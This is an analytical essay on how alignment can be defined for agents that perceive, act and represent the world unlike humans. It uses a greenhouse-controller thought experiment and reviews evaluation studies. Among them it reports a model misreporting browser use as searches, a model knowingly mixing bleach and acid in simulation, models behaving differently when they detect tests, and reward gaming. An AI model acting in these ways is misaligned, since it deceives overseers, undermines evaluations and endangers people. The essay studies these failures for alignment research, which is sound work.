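# Defining alignment for agents that perceive, act and represent the world differently from humans

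## The question, and the ways an agent can differ from a human

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend, want or value. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the concern in 1960, before it had that name. He warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that the purpose is the one they "really desire". Gabriel (2020) begins his survey of possible aims for alignment, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, with that warning.

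The phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016, and researchers have since used it for quite different projects. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should specify what has to match what. They find three common answers. Some researchers want a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions. Others want deployed systems, taken together with the society around them, to meet an outside moral standard. Still others want to prevent future systems that are more capable than people from optimising for outcomes that people do not want. These aims can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements reduces social harm, but researchers who fear an AI takeover may object that it makes a system with the wrong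 goals more competent.

None of these answers explains what makes it possible to compare the two sides. The comparison needs no explanation when two people in the same kitchen are arguing about dinner, but it does for the agents considered in *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025), a position paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper closes with six questions, the first of which is how to define and analyse alignment for "alternative intelligences" whose affordances and internal representations differ radically from those of humans.

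An affordance is something an environment allows a particular agent to do, given that agent's senses and means of acting. For example, a thin branch allows a sparrow to perch but offers little to a cow. Minai follows the psychologist James Gibson in treating affordances as relations between an environment and an agent, so the same branch has different affordances for different animals. A representation is an internal state of an agent that stands for something and plays a part in the agent's processing.

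Minai argues that an agent's values depend on its body. Its sensors and effectors determine what it can perceive and do in its environment. The agent learns to predict that environment at the level of detail that suits its affordances. Perception, prediction and inner drives together give it standing preferences about what to notice and how to act, and Minai holds that these preferences implicitly define its values. Two agents with very different affordances and internal states will therefore divide the world up differently and hold values about different things. They will typically have no common framework for agreeing on values, just as humans have none with other animals.

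If values are biases spread through everything an agent perceives and does, then comparing two agents' values means comparing nearly everything about them. On a simpler account, where a value might be just "do not injure people", the two agents would need to share only the concepts of a person and an injury.

The comparison with animals also gives Minai's argument less support than it seems to. People house-train dogs without agreeing with them about anything, and Minai settles for conduct that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost always, which he calls bounded alignment. He would reply that animals are the easy case. Nobody can imagine from the inside what it is like to be a bat, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example, but a person who swats at a bee understands why it stings, because people hit back too. An AGI agent might have no kin, face different hazards, age on another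 timescale if at all, and copy its own mind at will. These differences are a reason to expect worse trouble than with bees, but they do not prove that no shared framework exists, as Minai concedes by writing "typically". His argument does mean that somebody has to demonstrate a shared framework for each kind of agent before relying on one.

### Four parts of an agent

An agent can differ from a human in several ways, so "radically different" is too coarse a description. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A rock rarely qualifies. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, often does, until someone recycles it for scrap. More exactly, an agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions and affects its surroundings in ways that people can describe as pursuing goals. Four parts are enough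 to describe such a system.

Observations are the information an agent receives through its sensors or input channels. They differ from the state of the world, most of which any given agent never observes. Actions are what the agent can do, and a policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation.

An agent's world model is the set of states, entities and regularities it uses to predict its surroundings. It usually contains latent variables, which are quantities the agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. For example, when a doctor infers an infection from a thermometer reading and a blood count, the infection is the latent variable.

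The last part is the agent's goals or dispositions. Some agents have an explicit goal, while others only tend towards certain outcomes. Economists often write goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible state or outcome a number for its desirability. This is a strong assumption. Korinek and Balwit note that every utility function yields a ranking of outcomes but some rankings fit no utility function, and that human behaviour may be inconsistent with any utility function.

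Minai's list of core components (perception, behaviour, cognition, drives) maps fairly well onto these four. Affordances do not need a fifth entry because they arise from observations, actions and the environment together.

An agent can differ from a human in its observations, its actions or its world model without differing much in the other two. A dog following a scent trail, for example, differs from its handler far more in what it observes than in what it does. They walk the same path, but the dog is following a scent that the handler can't smell.

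A Spot robot differs from its human operator in the actions it can take. The operator can understand the pictures from its cameras, but the robot acts by driving motors in its four legs. Without the optional arm, it cannot carry out the instruction "pick up that cup", even if it and the operator have the same view of the cup.

A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, takes in and produces words, as people do, but processes them differently. It turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers call the space of possible lists its latent space. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Engels and others that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in that space, and the months in another. The models use these circles for modular arithmetic, which is counting that wraps around, so that four days after Friday is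 Tuesday.

The circle is a mild case, since people also know that the days of the week form a cycle, and a weekday is an ordinary human concept, here represented in an unfamiliar code. Pierucci and colleagues think that models may also use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Part of their support is a counting argument that an idealised internal state space has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions to name them. This shows that nameless properties exist, but not that any trained network computes with one, which they leave to experiment. Their distinction between locating a representation and interpreting it is more useful here. Researchers might find an internal state, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it stands for.

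They also distinguish three things people mean when they call an AI "alien": greater capability, goals that diverge from human ones, and ideas that no human was likely to have but anyone can follow after an explanation. None of these requires a concept that people lack. A system that outperforms every human may still represent the world in human terms, while a very limited system may represent it differently.

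The parts are independent only in the sense that a difference in one does not guarantee a difference in another. In agents that learn, the parts do shape each other, as Minai's argument requires. But a dog, a Spot robot and a language model pose different alignment problems, and a definition of alignment that works for one may fail for the others.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a greenhouse controller observes the spectrum of the light in the greenhouse and the levels of various ions in the water around the roots. It acts by opening and closing valves and adjusting lamps. To predict its next readings, it keeps 200 unlabelled numbers, which it updates continuously. These are latent variables in the sense above, and some may track things a gardener would recognise, while others may not. The owners want ripe tomatoes that are safe to eat.

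The controller differs from its owners in all of the first three parts. It can't look at, squeeze or taste the fruit as they do. Its actions are valve openings and lamp settings, which the owners could copy by hand but would never think of as steps in a recipe for growing tomatoes. An engineer could also locate a relevant number in the controller without being able to interpret it. They might establish that the 137th number climbs a few days before every good harvest, and that forcing it down delays the harvest, but still not know whether it stands for ripeness, something that accompanies ripeness in this greenhouse, or something people have no name for.

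The controller's policy is the rule that maps its readings and internal numbers to valve and lamp settings. The owners might have a utility function over harvests, or they might refuse to trade any amount of safety for any amount of ripeness, comparing two crops for ripeness only when the crops are equally safe. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, and if safety and ripeness both vary continuously, no utility function can represent them. So it may be impossible to give the controller the owners' utility function, even before considering how the controller differs from a human.

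### What the usual targets take for granted

Gabriel distinguishes six things that an agent could align with, in the simple case of one person and one agent. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and found that researchers often use the terms for them interchangeably. The survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports the same of values, goals and preferences. Each target also rests on an assumption about what the agent has in common with the person, and the table lists these assumptions beside Gabriel's definitions.

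| Target | The agent does what... | To pursue it, the agent must share with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | words or commands that pick out the same things for both |
| Expressed intentions | the person intends it to do | enough language, culture and custom to recover what the words leave out |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour shows they prefer | a way of describing the options the person chose among |
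| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | the facts that bear on the choice, in a form the person could take in |
| Interests or well-being | is objectively best for the person | some means of tracking what makes a human life go well |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | moral concepts, and a sense of which situations fall under them |

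Instructions can convey very little, even though they seem the least demanding target for alignment. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. The agent shared its designers' score but not their idea of a race. Gabriel writes that closing such gaps by aiming at intentions may require a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions that give words their implied meaning, whereas the greenhouse controller has no model of language at all.

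An agent that learns from revealed preferences has to connect people's choices with states it can represent, even though watching what people do seems to avoid the need for language. Suppose the controller received a record of which tomatoes the owners kept and which they threw away. The controller's world contains spectra, ions and 200 numbers, so it could learn nothing from the record until something connected each discarded tomato with a state it can represent. Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult even between agents of the same kind. Korinek and Balwit write that in a given environment one can translate back and forth between an agent's goals and its actions. Gabriel cites a result of Ng and Russell that undermines the translation from actions to goals, because for any observed behaviour there is a large set of reward functions that would make it optimal. *The Ethics of Advanced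 AI Assistants* (2024) adds that current practice relies heavily on preferences even though they can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adapted to bad circumstances.

Interests differ from the rest. Whether a tomato poisons somebody does not depend on what the controller represents or what the eater believes. The owners' interests can therefore serve as a standard for judging the controller, however much it differs from a human. They are still hard for the controller to pursue, because it has no evident way to tell a poisonous tomato from a safe one.

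### What alignment is, how to detect it, how to produce it

That split points to a confusion, in much of the literature, between three questions. The first is what it means for the greenhouse controller to be aligned with its owners. The second is how anyone would find out whether it is aligned. A laboratory could test the fruit, or an engineer could search the 200 numbers for one that tracks contamination. The third is how to build or train an aligned controller, and the answer might be a better sensor. Answering one question does not answer the others. A controller could be aligned even if no available test reveals it, and a test that happens to separate good controllers from bad ones may not show what makes them good.

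Minai separates the question of how to define alignment from the question of which architectures and learning processes would make agents easier to align. On the second question, he proposes building agents more like animals. Other writers blur the two questions. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) claims that value alignment "stands upon" a prior alignment of state representations, the forms in which human and machine each encode a situation. This could be a claim about what alignment is or advice about what engineers should do first, and the advice could be sound even if the definition were wrong. The surrounding text favours reading it as advice, because it calls the ordering a design principle.

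Measurement can lead to a similar mistake, in which a proxy for alignment is treated as alignment itself. Jha and colleagues recommend separating the ideal from the proxies that experimenters use. One proxy, which they call Preference Alignment, counts a system as aligned if it has preference-like states and those preferences are desirable by some normative standard. This gives experimenters something to measure in a language model that answers questions about what it prefers. For the greenhouse controller, it is unclear what would count as a preference-like state, so the proxy doesn't settle whether the controller is misaligned, aligned in some other sense, or not the kind of system the word applies to.

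Alignment also depends on whose wishes count. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes in everyone the system affects. In the greenhouse, direct alignment concerns the owners, while social alignment also includes whoever buys the tomatoes. The question of whose wishes count arises even for perfectly human-like agents, so we can mostly consider the owners alone when asking the harder question about different minds.

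Proposed definitions of alignment fall into four kinds. Under a behavioural definition, an agent is aligned if its conduct or its effects meet a stated standard, whatever goes on inside it. Under a preference-based definition, it is aligned if it acts to satisfy the preferences of the people it serves. Under a representational definition, alignment, or the possibility of it, depends on a suitable correspondence between the agent's internal representations and those of humans. Under an interpretation-based definition, alignment depends on which goals and beliefs the best overall interpretation of the agent would attribute to it, if it can be interpreted in human terms at all.

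## Behavioural definitions: alignment as acceptable conduct

People can ride horses and trust guide dogs to lead them across roads without a theory of how these animals understand the world. A rider judges a horse by what it does, such as whether it stops when she pulls on the reins and whether it bolts when a lorry passes. If a standard for conduct is enough for horses, it may be enough for artificial agents with much stranger minds, and alignment could then be defined without shared concepts.

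The argument for defining alignment by behaviour rests on more than convenience, because people fear what a misaligned agent would do. Suppose nobody can interpret a greenhouse controller's 200 internal numbers, but it delivers safe, ripe tomatoes every year whatever the weather. Its owners would have no reason to complain. Human concepts alone would not make a controller safe, since one that understood poison exactly as people do could still poison its owners.

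Minai makes the same comparison. He thinks people should expect no more alignment from an AGI agent than from well-behaved humans and trained animals, and nobody expects even an extensively trained pet to behave perfectly. Under his standard, bounded alignment, an agent's conduct must almost always be acceptable to almost all the people affected, but it need not be optimal. He models the term on bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers settle for a good enough option because they can't work out the best one.

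Requiring acceptable rather than optimal conduct makes a definition much easier to apply to unfamiliar agents, because people only have to judge what happened. To show that an agent acted less than optimally, they would have to rank everything it could have done, and people may be unable to do that for a controller with strange actions.

### Two tolerances

"Almost always" and "almost all" are separate allowances, so a precise version needs two numbers. Let ε be the largest allowed share of an agent's actions that a person finds unacceptable, and δ the largest allowed share of affected people for whom the agent exceeds ε. An agent is boundedly aligned, at tolerances ε and δ, if at least a share 1 − δ of the people it affects each find at least a share 1 − ε of its actions acceptable.

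This version judges the agent's conduct person by person, which can change the result. Suppose a tenth of the town objects to each thing a delivery robot does, but a different tenth each time, and the tolerances are 1% of actions and 10% of people. The robot would pass if each action were judged separately, because 90% of the town accepts each one. It fails when judged person by person, because everyone objects to one action in ten, well above the 1% tolerance.

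Neither version protects a fixed minority. If the robot always parks across the dropped kerbs, and only the 1% of residents who use wheelchairs mind, it passes at a δ of 1% even though it strands the same people every day.

Formal work on alignment already uses pairs of tolerances for other quantities. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) calls a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, from any given state and with probability at least 1 − δ, the social welfare it achieves is within ε of what the best policy would achieve. This definition requires a ranking of policies, which Minai avoids. The proof that such a policy can be computed also assumes that the agent's world model predicts the results of each action accurately enough, and halving ε cuts the permitted prediction error to a quarter. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) applies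 the tolerances to approximate agreement between agents about a list of objectives, each a function over a finite set of states. Both frameworks require a description of the world's states, while bounded alignment requires only people's verdicts.

No single value of ε suits every agent. If 99.9% of a dog's actions are acceptable and it does a thousand noticeable things a day, it misbehaves about once a day, and most owners would call it a good dog. An agent that acts a million times a day at the same rate commits 1,000 unacceptable acts a day. It would need an ε of one in a million to reduce that to one a day, and about 2.7 in a billion to reduce it to one a year.

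The tolerance ε must also depend on how much damage the agent can do. If an agent acts n times a day, and an unacceptable act does harm s on average, the expected harm is n × ε × s a day. If people will accept at most H a day, ε can be at most H / (n × s). A dog's s is limited by the injury its bite can cause. An agent that operates a dam has a far larger s. Nearly all of that expected harm comes from failures that may not have happened yet, so nobody can estimate s from the agent's record.

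A large number of harmless actions can also make the share of unacceptable ones misleadingly small. A controller that adjusts a lamp ten times a second performs 864,000 harmless actions a day. It could poison the entire crop once a day, and only about one in a million of its actions would be unacceptable. A limit on harm per day avoids this problem. It also removes the need to decide what counts as one action, which is even harder for agents with bodies unlike ours.

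Checking a strict tolerance takes many observations. A statistical rule of thumb is that an evaluator who has watched N actions without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. To confirm a rate of one failure a year for the agent that takes a million actions a day, the evaluator must observe about 1.1 billion actions without a failure. That would take the agent three years, or about 1,100 copies one day, provided that the copies face the same range of situations as the agent will in use.

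### Norms for a role

Minai lets the people affected decide what is acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment and proposes a more definite standard. An AI system should meet the norms appropriate to its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those norms. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person and might refuse to harm others.

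They argue that developers already work this way, though they don't describe it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people rate higher. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

Role norms handle the case of the wheelchair users better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding idea of agreement, in which developers owe each stakeholder a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Wheelchair users can reasonably reject a robot that blocks the kerbs, even if there are few of them. Writing a norm in advance also means that violating it counts as a breach even if nobody notices.

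Stakeholders may fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, and letting each party run its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. They concede that disagreement over systems that seriously harm others could end in conflict or exploitation, but hope the parties would at least settle on minimal safety standards.

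Some of these norms require more than behaviour. A car can keep to a speed limit without any concept of a limit, but the good assistant "understands and respects" the values of the person it assists. An agent with no human concepts might imitate such an assistant for a while, but it would fall short of the ideal because it lacked that understanding.

Driver and assistant are also old human jobs, and people had worked out how to do them well by the time anyone automated them. No human could balance a continent's electricity supply by making thousands of coordinated switching decisions a second, but people could still write some norms for an agent that did, such as keeping the frequency within a certain band and never cutting off a hospital. Regulators do something similar when they limit the lead in drinking water without describing how a treatment plant should operate. Such norms restrict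 effects, and they work as long as people can recognise and measure the effects that matter.

Norms of care are much harder to write for this role. When a driver hits someone in fog, a court can ask what a reasonable driver would have done. If the grid agent blacks out a town to save a region, the court has no reasonable person to compare it with, because nobody has ever been in its position. Hypothetical agreement doesn't help much either, because somebody has to describe the options to people before working out what they would agree to, and those options may include dangers that nobody has thought of. For a role that no human could fill, the standard is therefore just a list of limits on effects, and it covers only the harms its writers foresaw.

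### The new valve

Suppose two greenhouses have controllers, A and B, with the same valves and lamps. For two years they respond identically to identical readings, and all the tomatoes are safe to eat. Then the owners install a valve that lets each controller add disinfectant to the root water. A small dose kills mould and improves the harvest. A large dose improves it further but leaves a residue in the fruit. Controller A gives the small dose, and controller B gives the large one.

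This could be because A's designers penalised both poor harvests and residues in training, while B's designers penalised only poor harvests. Neither controller could produce a residue with the old valves, so the difference in training never affected their behaviour. A and B therefore have the same record over those two years and get the same score at any values of ε and δ.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two hypotheses about an agent as behaviourally equivalent under a testing regime if they assign the same probability to every set of results the regime could produce. More tests of the same kind can't separate such hypotheses, though the hypotheses may imply different conduct in situations outside the regime.

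A similar gap appears when the agent stays the same and its surroundings change. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical systems built on the same language model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The systems behave differently because behaviour depends on the model, its scaffolding (the prompts, tools and memory around it) and the context of use, so testing the model alone cannot establish how either system will behave. The disinfectant valve is new scaffolding in this sense.

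An evaluator also cannot measure the effect of some scaffolding on one model and assume it holds for every other. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models a prompt meant to help users check their answers. The prompt raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's.

The comparison with animals is weakest here. A horse keeps the same hooves for life, and its rider can judge how it will react to something new from how other horses have reacted. Controller B has no species to provide that kind of evidence. Minai asks whether AGI agents could come in a limited set of well-understood canonical models, like species or genera, instead of an uncontrolled variety. If they did, the records of other agents of the same model, including those that already had the extra valve, would be some evidence of how Controller B would behave.

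A defender of behavioural definitions can reply that B was never aligned, even during its two years of good behaviour. B was disposed to poison tomatoes before it had the means, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf. On this view, an agent is aligned if it *would* behave acceptably, whatever its record so far. Minai writes of an "aligned disposition", so bounded alignment is already close to this view.

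A definition based on how an agent would behave needs to specify the circumstances it covers. No agent, human or otherwise, would behave acceptably in all conceivable circumstances, and a definition limited to those the agent has already met only describes its past conduct. It is more sensible to state a range of sensors, actions and surroundings, and to claim alignment only within that range. Both controllers were safe with water valves and lamps, but only A might be safe with any valve we may fit.

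Philosophers have also found it hard to define a thing's dispositions by what it would do. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) discusses the simple conditional analysis, which David Lewis stated and then criticised. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to the stimulus. One kind of counterexample is the fink, such as a device that makes a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, yet beforehand it had no disposition to conduct. Another is the mimicker. A styrofoam cup isn't fragile, but it breaks when struck if someone who hates styrofoam is standing by to destroy it.

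Both have counterparts in AI. An agent that keeps learning resembles the wire with the fink, because experience with the new valve may change the disposition that the owners wanted to know about. This is one reason Minai expects factory tests to guarantee nothing about later behaviour. An agent that behaves well only because it has detected a test resembles the cup, because its good conduct is real but caused by the test.

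Evidence about dispositions therefore has to include trials with the new affordance, in simulation or at low power, before the agent gets full use of it. The evaluator needs some reason to think the agent behaves in the trial as it would in ordinary use, and needs to repeat the trial if the agent keeps learning. Even then, trials can't cover every case. We know that unbroken glasses are fragile because physicists understand what makes glass break. The equivalent for controller A would be to find out why it keeps residues low, which means studying the 200 numbers. The best evidence of alignment might therefore come from inside the agent, even though alignment itself could still be a matter of conduct.

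### How well tests predict use

Developers of behavioural tests often don't know how well their scores predict conduct in use. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, presents a broad behavioural benchmark but leaves comparison with incident reports and user complaints to future work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared test results with conduct after release for the company's own models. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers repeated the count on real traffic after the new model's release.

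When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that had already caused trouble and covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. The simulation's predicted rates also correlated strongly with the actual rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

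The worst forecast was for GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This happened 21 times as often as predicted (35.2 times per 100,000 conversations against a forecast of 1.7). Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also warn that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. By simple arithmetic, the chance of seeing it even once is about 10%. Their colleague Sheahan (2026) accepts in a separate post, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, that some failures will appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

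All of this concerns models that kept doing roughly what their predecessors did. Williams and colleagues say explicitly that their results are no evidence of robustness to step-changes in affordances, and the new valve is such a change.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) comes closer to testing that case. It gave six models eleven household and laboratory tasks in which the instruction was harmless but the scene contained a hazard. In one, the model was told to clear away a knife when the only free surface was a child's toy box. Each model faced the same hazards in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. Every setting included the information that revealed the hazard.

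Overall, the models took the dangerous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. The three models with openly available weights account for the whole increase, while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. One of the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. In chat it had looked as safe as the two GPT models, which stayed at or below 10% in both settings. So a new means of acting doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, but the chat results didn't predict which models it would affect.

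In 73% of unsafe episodes the model had flagged the danger before acting, so ignorance of the hazard explains only some of the failures. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, decided to mention this in its final report, and went ahead with pouring them. Whatever concept of the danger the model had, it still acted unsafely, which supports judging agents by their conduct. But a behavioural standard also has to count omissions, because an agent that did nothing would rarely do anything unacceptable. The GPT models left between a fifth and just over a quarter of the harmless tasks undone when they controlled the arm.

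Alt's study is a single-author preprint with eleven tasks and one simulated arm, and a language model judged the answers in the chat settings. The 78-point jump for DeepSeek's model is too large for grading errors to explain, but the rates themselves may not carry over to physical robots.

All such results are harder to interpret because the models can recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests and about 5% of those from real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) objects to calling this kind of result "awareness". A model that can sort transcripts when asked may not make the distinction unprompted, let alone act on it.

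Some models act differently when told they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gave 20 models 32 scenarios about starting a war, and their judgments changed when one added sentence told them that this was a test of alignment with human values. Other results conflict. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the effect could go in either direction, since a model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

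More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test when given one of these tasks. The grid agent would have the same reason for suspicion the first time it was offered control of a continent's grid.

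## Preference-based definitions: alignment as serving what people want

A list of limits on a grid agent's effects does not settle whether the agent should black out a town to save a region. People's preferences about blackouts can rank these two outcomes, even if nobody has thought about the switching decisions behind them. Under a preference-based definition, an agent is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as much as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject this definition, call it preference matching. In its usual form, a utility function U represents the person's preferences, and an aligned agent chooses the available policy with the highest expected U.

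This definition also means nobody has to write a new rule when the disinfectant valve arrives. The owners already prefer fruit without residue, so the large dose is wrong.

This works because the definition specifies what the agent should achieve but not how. Korinek and Balwit point out that people delegate work to an agent because it has abilities, knowledge or time that they lack, so they have to give it enough freedom to use them. That freedom also lets a misaligned agent do damage. But an owner who insisted on approving every valve setting would be running the greenhouse herself, and it would take longer. The more an agent's actions differ from human ones, the less sense it makes to prescribe them, and a definition based on outcomes doesn't require any resemblance.

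### Learning preferences from conduct

Nobody could write out the owners' utility function in full, so the agent has to learn it. *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposed three principles for such an agent. As Russell restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He adds that the uncertainty matters only if the machine can get more evidence about those preferences, because otherwise it could average over the objectives it considers possible and pursue the average.

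*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot, each with its own set of actions. At every step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, the two actions and a parameter θ, which encodes what the human cares about. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching the human. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning, it should help them get coffee without wanting any itself.

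In their example, the two players make office supplies. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that sees two staples can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3, and its best policy is to act as if θ were the average, 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples. The robot learns what to make from the human's choice even though the two have no action in common.

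The human also has a reason to teach. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two, for a reward of 1.02 instead of the 1 she would get for one of each. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid under 500 random sets of reward parameters. The robot collected more of the available reward after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations in which the human did as well as possible.

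The original game assumes the human plays rationally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes that assumption and gives a way to solve larger games.

An agent that is uncertain about people's preferences also has a reason to accept correction. Russell cites a result that such a robot never loses, in expectation, by letting the human switch it off. Suppose the greenhouse controller estimates that a new lamp schedule is equally likely to gain the owners 10 or lose them 6. Starting the schedule without asking is worth 2 on average. If the owners know whether the schedule is good and can veto it, asking is worth 5, because they will block it when it is bad. But if they can't tell and decide by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 1, and the controller does better to go ahead without them. So this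 argument for deference gets weaker as an agent's actions become harder for people to judge.

The players in the game can have completely different actions, but they share a single set of states. Both observe the state, and the reward depends on it. In the office, the state includes the numbers of paperclips and staples, which either player can count. The greenhouse controller and its owners have no such shared description.

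### What "safe to eat" refers to

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, calls this kind of gap the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He starts with an idealised person who reasons perfectly about probabilities, has a causal model of the world and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Even this person's utility depends mostly on latent variables, such as trees, cars and friends, which people infer from the light and sound that reach them. People care how these things really are, not just how they seem. For example, if someone you knew went missing ten years ago, you may hope they are living happily, although you may never find out.

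The inputs to such a utility function must therefore be parts of a human world model. They can't be observations, or complete physical descriptions of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. An agent trying to satisfy a person's preferences has to know what those parts correspond to outside the model, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem. Some pointers have no target, as when somebody wants the ghosts in their house to be happy. Others do seem to have one, such as the concept of a tree. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different world model could recognise trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like.

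Suppose an engineer finds that three of the controller's 200 numbers rose before every contaminated harvest on record. The 12th tracks the concentration of disinfectant in the root water. The 61st predicts a sudden change in ion levels, which happens because the owners flush the tanks whenever the laboratory reports contamination. The 90th tracks a shift in the light the leaves reflect when the roots are stressed.

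On past data, the instruction "keep this number low" would have worked equally well with any of the three. A controller that kept the 12th number low could still let in a different poison. One that kept the 61st low could do so by producing contamination that the laboratory's test misses, so that nobody flushes the tanks. One that kept the 90th low might do so by adjusting the lamps. By "safe to eat", the owners mean that the fruit would not harm a person who ate it, but the controller's world model may not include eaters. In that case, no combination of the 200 numbers corresponds to safety, and the engineer would have to give the controller new information before it could pursue safety.

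The 61st number illustrates a mistake that Wentworth describes with a grimmer example. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to any world whose pictures show mass graves, but they can't penalise killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It would then be optimising people's estimate of how good the world is, but people care about how good it actually is.

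Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would require them to foresee the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their world model. A medieval farmer could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. Wentworth concludes that the AI inherits the human's mistakes if it uses the human's world model, but that the things the human values may be undefined if it uses its own. A single agent can have the same problem when it adopts a new theory of the world and its old goals no longer refer to anything, which researchers call an ontological crisis.

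A reviewer replies below Wentworth's post that people don't have one fixed world model either, because they learn, and their values somehow survive. If the owners learned that an unfamiliar mould makes people ill, they would consider tomatoes with that mould unsafe without feeling that what they wanted had changed. So the owners' preferences must already apply across many possible models of the world, which is some reason to hope that they could apply to the controller's model too. The reviewer accepts that somebody still has to explain how.

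"Safe to eat" has a target, unlike the happiness of ghosts, so the definition still makes sense for it. But the controller lacks a connection to that target.

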